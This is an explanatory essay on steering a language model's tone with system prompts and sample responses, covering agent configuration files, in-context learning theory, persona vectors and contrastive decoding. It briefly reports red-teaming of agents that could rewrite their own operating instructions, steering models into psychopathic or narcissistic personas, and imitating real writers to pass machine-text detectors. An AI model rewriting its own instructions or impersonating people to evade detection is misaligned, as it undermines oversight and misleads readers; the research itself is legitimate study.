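# Steering a language model's tone and behaviour with sample responses, and where it fails

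## What are sample responses and general instructions, and where do they sit in a model's configuration?

Developers steer a language model's tone and behaviour largely by writing text for it to read. This text includes general instructions, such as "be warm and brief", and sample responses, which are finished answers for the model to imitate. Both usually sit in configuration files, which software loads into the model's input at the start of every session, before anything the user types. A shop can give its support assistant a particular voice this way without training its own model.

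The method works because a language model predicts text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The context window is the longest sequence it can take in at once. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, gives sizes from the low hundreds of thousands of tokens up to one million. The model can use only the text in this window and what training has stored in its weights, the numbers that define it, so the configuration, the conversation and any documents all have to fit in the window.

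Let *c* stand for the configuration, *h* for the conversation so far, and *y* for the reply, made up of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. The probability of a given reply is then

P(y | c, h) = P(y₁ | c, h) × P(y₂ | c, h, y₁) × P(y₃ | c, h, y₁, y₂) × …

The configuration appears in every factor, so it affects every word of the reply. The conversation does too, and each word also depends on the words before it. If a reply opens with an apology, the rest has to follow on from that.

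Steering by text changes *c* but not the weights. Training changes the weights, so the same *c* and *h* produce different probabilities. Activation steering changes the intermediate results of the model's computation, called activations, while the model runs, and leaves the text and the weights unchanged.

### Base models, tuned models and few-shot prompts

A base model has been trained only to continue text. Given a customer's question, it may continue with more customer questions, because lists of questions are common in the documents it learned from. A tuned model has had further training to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. Most products use tuned models, which have a default assistant style that is polite, articulate and much the same from one subject to the next. A configuration file is meant to move the model from that style towards a chosen persona, which is the character,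 voice and dispositions it shows in a conversation.

A prompt with no sample responses is called zero-shot, and one with a few is called few-shot. Researchers call the samples demonstrations, shots or in-context examples. In one OpenAI example, the developer's text contains three short product reviews labelled "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative", and the model labels a new review in the same one-word form. This is called in-context learning because the model adapts to a pattern in the text before it, with no change to its weights, so the reviews no longer have an effect if the developer deletes them.

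Labelling reviews is an easy case because each review has a right answer and the three examples cover all three answers. When a sample response is written for its tone, there is no single right answer, and the model has to work out which features of the sample matter because developers rarely say.

### What loads before the user speaks

Text from different parties enters the context window in a set order and with different degrees of authority. In OpenAI's interface, the developer writes a developer message, which other companies call a system prompt, and the end user writes user messages. OpenAI gives developer messages priority over user messages. It compares the developer message to a function in a programming language and user messages to the function's arguments, because the developer supplies the rules and the user supplies the material the model applies them to. A developer message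 usually starts with the model's identity, followed by instructions, examples and background material, though OpenAI says the best order may vary by model. Sample responses therefore tend to come after the general instructions and have the same priority.

The model receives this text only because software keeps sending it. OpenAI's interface has an `instructions` setting that gives high-level guidance on tone and goals for a single request. If the developer's program leaves the instructions out of the next request, the model answers without them.

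Agents, which are models given tools and left to work through tasks over many steps, usually get their standing text from files. AGENTS.md is a common name for a file of operating instructions, and CLAUDE.md serves a similar purpose in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, Claude once depended on CLAUDE.md for memory, information and guidance, but separate memory and skill files now provide some of these.

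OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. It connects a model of the owner's choice to messaging apps, files and tools. Its configuration is a folder of plain text files, divided more finely than most. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a group of OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to break them. They describe two parties who shape such an agent. The model's provider does so mainly through training, and the owner does so through instruction files, tool permissions and deployment settings. The table is based on the file map in OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*.

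| File | What it is for | When the model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions: rules, priorities, how to use memory, notes on local tools | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name, "vibe" and emoji | Every session |
| USER.md | The user's stable preferences and communication style, as directives | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
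| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions, in short form | Private main session only |
| memory/ | A log for each day | Mostly on demand |
| skills/ | Instructions for particular kinds of task | A short list always, the full text on demand |
| BOOTSTRAP.md | A first-run script for choosing the agent's name and character | Once, after which the owner or agent deletes it |
| BOOT.md | An optional checklist | When OpenClaw's central process starts, if the owner has switched it on |

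OpenClaw builds a fresh system prompt for every run. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the prompt opens with fixed sections about tools, persistence on a task and safety, followed by the workspace files under the heading "Project Context". The parts that change from turn to turn, such as notes on the current chat channel, come last, and the conversation itself follows the system prompt. OpenClaw puts stable text first partly because a server can reuse its earlier computation as long as the opening of the prompt stays identical.

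Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, arranges the same files differently. It puts SOUL.md first, as the agent's identity, and the project files and the user's profile later, according to Nous Research's *prompt assembly*. It also loads only one kind of project file per session. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that if a folder holds both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, Hermes loads AGENTS.md and ignores CLAUDE.md. Any sample responses in CLAUDE.md would then have no effect.

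By default, OpenClaw passes on at most 20,000 characters from any one file and 60,000 from all files combined, and it cuts any excess and leaves a marker. Part of a long collection of sample responses may therefore never reach the model. Persona text is usually short enough to avoid this. In the sample readout in OpenClaw's *Context*, SOUL.md accounts for 912 of the system prompt's 38,412 characters, a little over 2 per cent, while notes on tools take up more than twenty times as much space as SOUL.md.

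For OpenAI's GPT-5 models, OpenClaw can also add its own instruction to use a friendlier tone, which may conflict with an owner's instruction to "be blunt" in the persona file, SOUL.md. Sub-agents, which an agent starts for delegated tasks, receive the operating instructions and tool notes but not SOUL.md, so a sub-agent drafting a message to a customer doesn't have that file's instructions on tone.

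Shapira and colleagues note that their agents could rewrite any of these files during a conversation, including their own operating instructions. Nothing in a configuration file forces the model to comply. OpenClaw describes even the safety text in its system prompt as advisory, and it directs owners who need hard limits to tool policies and approval steps, which software enforces. An instruction about tone has no such enforcement and only makes some replies more probable and others less. Researchers have measured how well models keep following these files over long sessions.

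### Four kinds of text in a configuration file

OpenClaw's starter files show most of what people write in a configuration. Its *SOUL.md template* consists almost entirely of general instructions, which describe how to behave across many cases. Examples are "Have opinions" and an instruction to be concise when needed and thorough when it matters. Instructions like these leave the wording and much of the judgement to the model.

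Some general instructions have little effect because they describe roughly how a tuned model already behaves by default. One is "maintain professionalism at all times", which OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* gives as an example of a bad rule, the kind that produces "mush".

Adding the reason to a rule gives a model more information in barely more space. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* tells the agent to prefer `trash` to `rm`, which deletes files for good, because "recoverable beats gone forever". The rule itself covers only those two commands, but the reason gives a model grounds for caution about overwriting a document or emptying a database. A reason can also show where a rule stops. For example, the case for `trash` is weaker if a file is already safely backed up.

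A sample response shows the exact wording, length and manner of one answer, but doesn't specify how far these should carry over to other answers. OpenAI's guide includes an example in a prompt for a coding assistant. The prompt's general instructions ask for variable names with underscores, an older keyword for declaring variables, and plain code without formatting. The sample response is a single line of code that declares a variable for a first name and follows all three instructions. Because the sample matches the instructions, there is little room for misreading. OpenClaw's starter persona file has no sample responses, although OpenClaw's personality guide cites OpenAI's view that examples belong in the same high-priority layer as tone and goals.

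A labelled bad example is a piece of unwanted text with a note that it is unwanted. The SOUL.md template has two, "Great question!" and "I'd be happy to help!", with an instruction to the agent to skip them. Such an example can be far more exact than "avoid filler", but it also puts the unwanted words into the context window, where only the label distinguishes them from text to imitate.

Real files mix these kinds freely, and content is divided between files less strictly than their names suggest. The AGENTS.md template leaves personality and tone to SOUL.md, but it also advises the agent to send one thoughtful reply instead of several fragments and to stay silent in a group chat when it would only say "yeah" or "nice". People in the chat would see these habits as part of the agent's personality.

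### A configuration for a bicycle shop

Suppose that a bicycle shop writes this file for its support assistant:

> *Instructions*
>
> Be warm and brief.
>
> Be honest about faults.
>
> *Sample responses*
>
> To a customer whose brakes squeal the day after a service: "I'm so sorry about the noise. It sounds as if we left grease on the disc, which is our mistake. Bring the bike in any day this week and we'll clean it for free."
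>
> To a customer who received a helmet in the wrong size: "I'm sorry, we packed the wrong one. The right size goes out today, and we'll pay for the return."
>
> To a customer whose new tyre went flat on its second ride: "I'm sorry about the flat. That tyre has a weak sidewall and we should have stopped selling it. We'll fit a different make at no charge."

The text has two general instructions, neither with a reason, and three sample responses that follow both. Each response is friendly, runs to two or three sentences, and admits what went wrong. In OpenAI's interface, the text would go in the developer message, with the instructions before the sample responses. In OpenClaw, it would suit SOUL.md.

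They have something else in common. All three answer complaints, and all three open with an apology.

Now a customer asks what time the shop opens on Saturday. The samples fit two rules equally well: a sensible one, to apologise when the shop has let someone down, and a silly one, to begin every reply with an apology. Nothing in the file shows which the shop intended. The instructions hardly help, since a short apology is both warm and brief. A person would choose the sensible rule without noticing the choice, because people know what apologies are for. A tuned model may well choose it too, since its training included many apologies, but then the right answer comes from its training rather than the file. OpenAI's three product reviews avoid this ambiguity because they include one review of each type.

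The samples also all show the shop at fault and offering a free remedy. If a customer writes that they rode into a kerb and bent a wheel, a model that follows the samples closely might accept the blame and promise a free repair, while the instruction "be honest about faults" suggests a friendly reply that quotes a price. The shop could settle the Saturday question with a fourth sample that gives the opening hours without an apology, or by adding "apologise when we have let a customer down, because an apology for nothing sounds insincere" to the instructions, but neither addition would make clear who should pay for the wheel.

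## How does a model turn a few sample responses into a way of behaving?

The bicycle shop's three sample responses don't show whether its assistant should apologise to a customer who only wants the Saturday opening hours. Whether it does will depend on what the model extracts from them. The model may infer what kind of task or speaker the samples come from, continue patterns that repeat across them, or condense them into an internal representation of the task. Researchers have evidence for each of these, but mostly from short tasks with one right answer, such as naming a country's capital, so applying the findings to tone takes some extrapolation.

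### Inferring a hidden task or persona

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that in-context learning arises from predicting ordinary documents. A biography usually keeps to one subject and one style, so a model must infer what kind of document it has been given to predict the next sentence well. The same ability helps with prompts. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although few real documents consist of such a list.

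Xie and colleagues use the word "concept" for the hidden property that the examples share. In their account, a model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it has learned, weighted by how probable each one is given the examples:

P(reply | samples) = Σ P(reply | concept, samples) × P(concept | samples)

As examples accumulate, one concept takes nearly all the weight. Xie and colleagues proved that, for an artificial kind of document, predictions then become as good as possible if the examples meet a condition they call distinguishability. This condition requires each example to carry enough information about the right concept to outweigh the noise from stringing unrelated examples together. The behaviour of small models they trained on such documents largely matched the theory, and accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples.

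For tone, the hidden concept would be a persona. Three warm, brief replies make a friendly shop assistant a more probable author than a solicitor. The model can then draw on what it learned in training about how friendly shop assistants write, even in situations that no sample covers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this idea to training. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters from its first training data, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Applying the same question to sample responses suggests that a sample may bring in traits its writer didn't intend, which may affect the model's answers to unrelated requests. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's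 behaviour their account explains.

### Pattern copying and function vectors

Inside a model, each token passes through a series of layers, where components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If the text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of B. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it, which lets the induction head find the token that came after A.

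In the bicycle shop's file, "sorry" follows "I'm" in every sample. Once a reply starts with "I'm", induction heads would make an apology more likely, whatever the customer asked. If this account is right, openings, stock phrases and sentence patterns should carry over easily, along with wording the shop never thought about. Exact copying helps less when a request and its answer share no wording with the samples.

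Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads also play a major part in more general in-context learning, in both small and large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that removing induction heads from small models built only from attention heads harms in-context learning. It describes the mechanism in larger models as more complicated, though it still retrieves tokens by matching repeated sequences.

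In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues gave models lists of worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and recorded each attention head's average output. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer taught the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. A small number of heads did the most to restore the correct answers. The sum of those heads' average outputs is a function vector, an abstract representation of the task.

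When Todd and colleagues added the vector to a model's activations, the model performed the task with no examples in the prompt. Across six tasks, average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked within ordinary sentences that looked nothing like the original lists. If a model represents a tone in the same way, a few samples could affect replies to requests unlike those in the samples. However, tasks such as finding opposites or plurals are much simpler than adopting a tone, and their outputs are only a word or so long.

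### Which accounts compete?

Induction heads and function vectors are rival explanations of the same few-shot results. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The study switched off one kind of head while leaving on the strongest heads of the other kind, then measured accuracy on 19 language tasks. In models above a billion parameters, switching off induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as switching off random heads, while switching off the heads that carry function vectors lowered it far more.

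Yin and Steinhardt disagree with Olsson and colleagues in large part because the two teams measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and Yin and Steinhardt confirmed that in all but the smallest models this depends more on induction heads than on function-vector heads. Tone runs through a whole reply and is in some ways closer to continuous text than to a one-word answer, so induction heads may matter more for tone than the accuracy results suggest. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training, and that none changed the other way.

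*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports evidence favouring induction heads. Removing all of them lowered two small models' performance on synthetic token sequences to chance and made a third's much worse, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. However, the task consisted entirely of repeated patterns, and the comparison doesn't rule out that some of the removed heads also carried function vectors.

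The inference account describes what the model's computation achieves, and attention heads could carry out that computation. The inference and attention-head accounts conflict only over whether a model represents any overall structure or just copies local patterns. Park and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of words produced by walking around a hidden grid, and took its sudden improvement as a sign that it had inferred the grid. In a 2026 blog post, Arditi replied that induction heads could have produced the improvement by collecting pairs of neighbouring words.

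Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tested both explanations by mixing walks around a grid with walks around a ring. The model's activations held both layouts at once, in separate directions. The researchers had expected pure copying to produce a single blend. When they transplanted activations from a run on one layout into a run on the other, the first layout's neighbouring words became more probable. This happened even for pairs that never appeared in the second run, though for those pairs the effect emerged only in later layers. The researchers concluded that inference and copying operate side by side. They tested one fairly small model on an artificial task, but the conclusion fits what the bicycle shop might see, which is a model that is friendly in new situations but also says "I'm sorry" when no apology is called for.

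### A formula for the effect of each sample

The inference account leads to a simple formula for how samples change a model's behaviour. Odds compare the probability of one possibility with that of its alternative, so 75% is the same as 3 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero when the two possibilities are equally likely and negative when the one in question is the less likely. For a persona,

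log-odds of the persona = prior log-odds + evidence from sample 1 + evidence from sample 2 + …

The prior log-odds describe the model before it reads any samples. The evidence from a sample is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability if the persona applies and its probability if the persona doesn't. The prior log-odds plus the evidence from each sample give the total log-odds, which convert back to a probability as 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

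Suppose a shop wants a blunt assistant. With invented numbers, let the prior log-odds of a blunt assistant over the default one be −4, a probability of about 2%, and let each blunt sample add 1.2. Each sample is then about 3.3 times as probable from a blunt assistant as from the default one. After two samples the log-odds are −4 + 2.4 = −1.6, a probability of about 17%. The probability rises to 69% after four samples and 96% after six.

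The curve is S-shaped. The first two samples add about 15 percentage points, the next two 52, and the two after that 27, although all six carry equal evidence. A developer who stopped after two might wrongly conclude that samples don't work.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) measured how the number of examples in a prompt affects how likely Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is to answer in line with a persona. It tested five personas that the model normally resists, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. In each example, the assistant answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it would say a particular statement. The researchers put up to 128 examples in the prompt and recorded the probability the model assigned to the answer that matched the persona. As examples were added, this probability rose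 slowly, then quickly, then levelled off.

The simple formula overstates the effect of later examples, so Bigelow and colleagues made the evidence from *N* examples grow in proportion to N^(1−α), where α is a number between 0 and 1 that they fit to the data. The new formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with results they had kept out of the fitting. The table applies this formula to the blunt assistant, with an invented α of 0.3.

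| Blunt samples | Probability if each adds equal evidence | Probability with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 17% | 11% |
| 4 | 69% | 30% |
| 6 | 96% | 55% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 88% |

Diminishing returns make sense if the samples resemble one another, because a near-copy of an earlier sample adds little new information. They also delay the crossover, the point where the persona becomes more likely than not, from the fourth sample to the sixth, compared with the case where every sample adds equal evidence.

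### Where models depart from the formula

Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the formula describes average behaviour better than it describes individual answers. The formula also compares a persona with only one alternative, while a real configuration has to distinguish among many possible manners. Their main experiments measured "Yes" and "No" answers, which a model can get right without writing in the persona's voice. Personas that were already fairly plausible under the model, such as one with an interest in science, produced curves that rose more sharply or levelled off sooner. A shop that wants an assistant slightly less formal than the default may therefore need much less evidence than one that wants a rude assistant.

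Coin-flip experiments help distinguish a poor starting expectation from poor updating. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models often start with the wrong expectation about a coin but adjust to the flips they see broadly as Bayes' rule requires. Bayes' rule is the standard method for combining a prior with evidence, and the log-odds formula is one way of writing it. *BayesBench* (2026) reports larger errors over runs of 100 flips. Smaller models often stayed too close to an even chance, and larger ones often became far too confident.

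Other studies disagree about how closely models follow Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models followed it more closely, but *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally break it when they update in context. In an experiment in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model with a strong prior gave a probability of 0.51 after reading new evidence. Combining the same prior and evidence explicitly gave 0.74, so the model seems to have ignored its prior. Most of these studies examined the probabilities models assigned to coins or factual statements, and tone may not behave the same way. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which samples help than for predicting how many a shop needs.

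When two possibilities remain open, a model might average them or choose one. Under the averaging that Xie and colleagues describe, a model with even odds on "always apologise" would apologise to about half of the customers who ask about opening hours. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) suggests that a model may instead act only on the likelier possibility. It would then apologise to nearly all of these customers or hardly any, and a small edit to the file could switch it from one to the other.

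### Why variety matters more than repetition

The formula explains the bicycle shop's problem. Suppose the sensible rule, "apologise when the shop is at fault", and the silly one, "always apologise", start at even odds. If the probability of an apology to each of the three complaints is 0.95 under either rule, each sample multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.95, or 1. The odds therefore stay at 1 to 1, however many samples of this kind the shop adds.

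Suppose we add a reply that gives the Saturday hours without an apology, and that its probability is 0.95 under the sensible rule and 0.05 under the silly one. The odds become 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1 in favour of the sensible rule, which is a probability of 95%. The three complaints still provide evidence for warmth and brevity, but no number of further complaints could separate the two rules, because both predict the same reply to every complaint. In the terms of Xie and colleagues, the rules are not distinguishable from complaints alone.

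Even odds are only a convenient assumption. Training probably favours the sensible rule, but a preference for simplicity might favour the silly one, because it has no condition attached. Kowalyshyn and colleagues found that their model needed more context to settle on the grid than on the ring, which takes fewer connections to describe. It is still unclear whether models have a similar bias towards simple rules of behaviour.

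*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports signs inside models that clear examples count for more. A function vector for a prompt with several examples is close to a weighted sum of parts, one from each example, much as evidence adds up in the formula. The researchers then tested prompts with two ambiguous examples for every clear one. An ambiguous example fitted two tasks at once, such as changing a word's characters and leaving the word unchanged. The heads that carry function vectors gave more attention to the clear examples, and the difference grew when each example could take in information from earlier ones.

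If tone works similarly, the opening-hours sample would influence the decision to apologise more than any one complaint would. Position would matter too. Wang and colleagues found that when all the examples were clear, the heads mostly favoured the later ones, though less strongly in longer lists. Their main results come from testing a model with about 2 billion parameters on simple word tasks.

The opening-hours sample doesn't help with the bent wheel, because a plain answer about Saturday is consistent with both "always offer a free repair" and "offer a free repair when the shop is at fault". To distinguish these rules, the shop needs a sample in which the customer caused the damage and the reply quotes a price. It could instead write the rule as a general instruction, but samples that contradict it may weaken its effect. Gupta and colleagues found that the flips in the coin experiments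 had more influence than an explicit statement of the coin's bias.

### Personas as directions in the model's activations

The persona in the formula has a rough counterpart in persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Researchers can find one by averaging the activations when the model shows a trait and when it doesn't, then subtracting one average from the other. Anthropic studied persona vectors for traits such as "evil", sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, adding one of these vectors to a model's activations causes the matching behaviour, and training data, system prompts and in-context examples can all shift a model's activations along the same directions. Samples and general instructions may therefore affect character partly in the same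 way.

Software can extract a trait's vector automatically from a plain description of the trait, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods. It can also use the vector to measure the trait in the model's activations after the model has processed the prompt and before it writes anything. A developer who can see those activations could then check whether new samples have shifted the persona, without waiting for a bad reply.

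Bigelow and colleagues added such vectors and varied the number of examples. Within a moderate range, the vector raised or lowered the log-odds by a constant amount, as if it had changed the prior, and the examples added their evidence to that. In the invented case with diminishing returns, a vector that added 2 to the log-odds would move the crossover from the sixth sample to the third. Their predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. Larger vectors did not have this regular effect.

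### The pull of the default assistant style

In a tuned model, much of the prior comes from training to be a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared this default with other personas by having three open models play 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and pirate, and recording their activations as they answered. The main dimension along which the roles differed ran from assistant-like characters to fantastical ones. The models' default behaviour lay very close to the assistant-like end, and somewhere in the middle on the other main dimensions.

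Lu and colleagues call the direction from the average role to the default the Assistant Axis. When they pushed a model away from the default end, it more readily took on a role completely, and pushing further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Without any push, models given a role such as lawyer typically kept describing themselves as AI. A very similar axis exists in the base version of one of the models, so later training seems to have set the model's position along a dimension it already had.

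The researchers concluded that training ties models only loosely to this position. The pull towards it can still be strong if models start from the default and some kinds of context can move them far from it. For example, Lu and colleagues saw models drift in emotionally charged conversations, while coding and other bounded tasks kept them close to the default. A shop assistant mostly handles bounded tasks, so it may tend to slip back into the default style.

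Everyday instructions often fail to overcome this pull. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a model playing a six-year-old that answers "1,538 degrees Celsius" when asked for the melting point of iron. When they told Qwen-2.5-14B to act as a student who is bad at mathematics, it still solved 91% of the problems, compared with 92.5% when it played a good student.

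### Measuring and scaling a system prompt's effect

Dong and colleagues measure a system prompt's effect by running the model twice at every token, once with the developer's prompt and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each run gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which the model converts into a probability. The difference between the two sets of scores is what the developer's prompt contributes. Contrastive decoding adds more of that difference before the model picks a token:

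adjusted score = score with developer's prompt + α × (score with developer's prompt − score with default prompt)

This α is a strength setting that the developer chooses, and it is unrelated to the α in the diminishing-returns formula. When the strength is zero, the model behaves as usual.

The gap between two tokens' scores is the log-odds of one against the other, so the method fits the earlier formula. It keeps the default log-odds unchanged and multiplies the prompt's contribution by 1 + α. As an invented example, suppose the only possible replies are "1,538 degrees" and "really, really hot". The default prompt gives the exact figure log-odds of 4, and the instruction to play a child subtracts 3. The log-odds are then 1, so the model still gives the figure 73% of the time, because the default outweighs the instruction. With α at 1, the instruction subtracts 6, the log-odds fall to −2,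 and the model gives the figure only 12% of the time.

Results on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters follow this pattern. When Qwen-2.5-14B played the weak student, it solved only 11% of the problems at an α of 2. When it was told to write like someone of a given age, from 6 to 25, an α of 2 reduced its average error in reading level from 3.4 school grades to 1.8. Tasks that conflict most with helpfulness needed the highest α, while 0.5 to 1 was usually best for tasks such as following formatting rules.

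The method also makes short descriptions more effective, but adding more description can help more. On a test of how far persona statements can shift a model's answers, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.60 with one statement, 0.73 when contrastive decoding amplified that statement (α = 2), and 0.85 with five statements and no contrastive decoding. Dong and colleagues amplified instructions and persona statements, but the calculation would apply equally to a system prompt that contains sample responses. It would also amplify any misleading pattern in those responses, such as an apology in every reply.

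A high α can make a model perform worse. At an α of 2, Qwen-2.5-14B's score as the good student fell to 75.5%. In another test, models had to answer questions within one subject and refuse all others. As α went from 0 to 2, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of ordinary off-topic questions rose from 18% to 81%, but the share of legitimate questions it accepted fell from 99% to 44%. Dong and colleagues write that acceptance holds steady, but their main results contradict this.

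The model still accepts most legitimate questions when the default prompt is replaced with a description of the unwanted behaviour, such as an assistant that answers every question regardless of its role. With this contrast and an α of 3, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 96% of legitimate questions and refused 63% of ordinary off-topic ones, but it refused under 5% of off-topic questions written to trick it. Contrastive decoding roughly doubles the computation for each reply and requires access to the model's scores, so it mainly suits developers who run an open model themselves.

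## How well can sample responses reproduce a tone or a person's writing style?

How far a configuration can move a model from its default assistant style depends partly on the target style. A register, such as formal or humorous, is a broad manner that many writers share and that appears throughout the training data. A product personality is more specific, because a company invents its own mix of habits and wants it in every reply. One person's style is harder still to reproduce, since most people couldn't describe their own.

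### Formal, humorous and informal registers

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) mainly studied activation steering in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, but they measured plain prompting as a comparison. They asked nine open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters 90 open-ended questions, ten in each of nine languages. They added a single clause to each question, such as "Respond informally, in a relaxed, conversational way", and included no sample responses.

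A model judge, Qwen-3-8B, gave each answer one mark for register and another for relevance, both from 0 to 2. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, as a percentage:

score = 2 × register × relevance / (register + relevance)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two marks, so a model can't score well by telling jokes and ignoring the question. With both marks rescaled to 0–1, a relevance of 1 and a register of 0.25 give a score of 40%, while an ordinary average would give 63%.

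| Register requested | Average score | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 99.2 | 96.6 | 100 |
| Serious | 98.2 | 95.1 | 99.7 |
| Humorous | 83.9 | 67.4 | 95.3 |
| Informal | 41.5 | 16.3 | 76.3 |

Tuned models are already polite and articulate, so writing formally or seriously requires little change. The near-perfect scores may therefore reflect the models' defaults more than the effect of prompting. Requests about reasoning show a weaker bias towards default behaviour. The models averaged 95.0 when told to reason step by step and 76.3 when told to give only the final answer.

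Larger models weren't reliably better at informality. The smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, had the highest score, while Qwen-2.5-14B scored 28.6 and its 3-billion-parameter sibling 52.9.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The judge rates how "formal and polite" a text is, so a relaxed but courteous answer could lose marks for informality. Even so, if the informal score reverses that scale, an average of 41.5 means that the typical answer fell between neutral and clearly formal, despite an explicit request to relax. The difficulty is not limited to prompting. The adaptive form of activation steering that Gurgurov and colleagues developed scored even lower on informality, at 15.4, although it beat prompting on average across all the attributes they tested.

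"Informal" can mean anything from contractions to slang, and a sample response would show which the developer means. Samples might therefore help most where the instruction alone worked worst, but this experiment didn't test them. It also used fairly small models from 2024, and larger current ones may write informally more readily.

### Product personalities

OpenAI has published four personality prompts for developers to adapt, called professional, efficient, fact-based and exploratory. Each opens with a description of the assistant, such as "focused, formal, and exacting AI Agent" in the professional prompt. Short rules follow on topics such as length, layout, vocabulary and the relationship with the user, which for the professional assistant is "cordial but transactional". Some rules are prohibitions. The efficient assistant must leave out greetings, emojis and closing remarks, and the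 professional one must not comment on the user's spelling.

Three of the four prompts also limit where the personality applies. If the user asks for an email or a code comment, the user's purpose should set its tone. This limit would be hard to convey through samples alone, because a model would have to see several kinds of request and work out why the tone changed between them.

None of the prompts contains a sample reply. The closest is a phrase in the fact-based prompt, "based on the provided context…", which illustrates a suitably qualified statement. OpenAI relies on description instead, although it generally advises developers to use examples. Description suits a personality that has to work across many subjects, because it doesn't tie the tone to one answer's subject or layout. But the model has to interpret phrases like "cordial but transactional", and may do so differently from what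 the developer intended.

OpenAI says that personality instructions steer tone reliably, but it illustrates each prompt with only one answer from GPT-5.2 and doesn't show what the model would have written without the prompt. With the professional personality, the model wrote a formal email announcing a $75 daily allowance in a company's travel policy, but most models would announce a travel policy formally anyway. With the efficient personality, it wrote a grocery list for tomato soup. The list has no greeting or closing remark, as the prompt requires, but it runs to 18 items, ten of them optional, even though the prompt asks for concise answers. OpenAI advises developers to start with a minimal personality and test it before adding more.

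### Imitating ordinary writers

A personal style is much harder to put into rules, so samples of the person's writing are the natural way to convey it. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Catch Me If You Can?* with 400 ordinary writers: 50 news journalists, 100 Reddit users, 100 bloggers and 150 employees of the energy company Enron, whose emails became public after its collapse.

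For each test, the researchers held back one text by the writer and had GPT-4.1 summarise it. They gave a model the summary, a target length and five other randomly chosen texts by the same writer, and told it to write a text indistinguishable from the writer's own work. For comparison, they gave some models only the summary and target length. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each produced more than 40,000 imitations.

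Wang and colleagues scored the imitations in several ways. For authorship attribution, they trained classifiers on other texts by the same writers to pick a text's author from a list of candidates, and counted a success when the imitated writer was among the classifier's top five guesses. For authorship verification, they tested whether the imitation and the original they had held back would be judged to have the same author. They also ran the imitations through GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text. The table gives percentages for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the stronger models.

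| Genre | Attribution, genuine text | Attribution, no samples | Attribution, five samples | Verification, no samples | Verification, five samples | Passed as human, no samples | Passed as human, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 95 | 88 | 92 | 94 | 97 | Under 1 | 20 |
| Emails | 80 | 29 | 60 | 86 | 96 | 2 | 54 |
| Reddit | 90 | 19 | 36 | 53 | 66 | 1 | 21 |
| Blogs | 96 | 20 | 44 | 10 | 21 | Under 1 | 19 |

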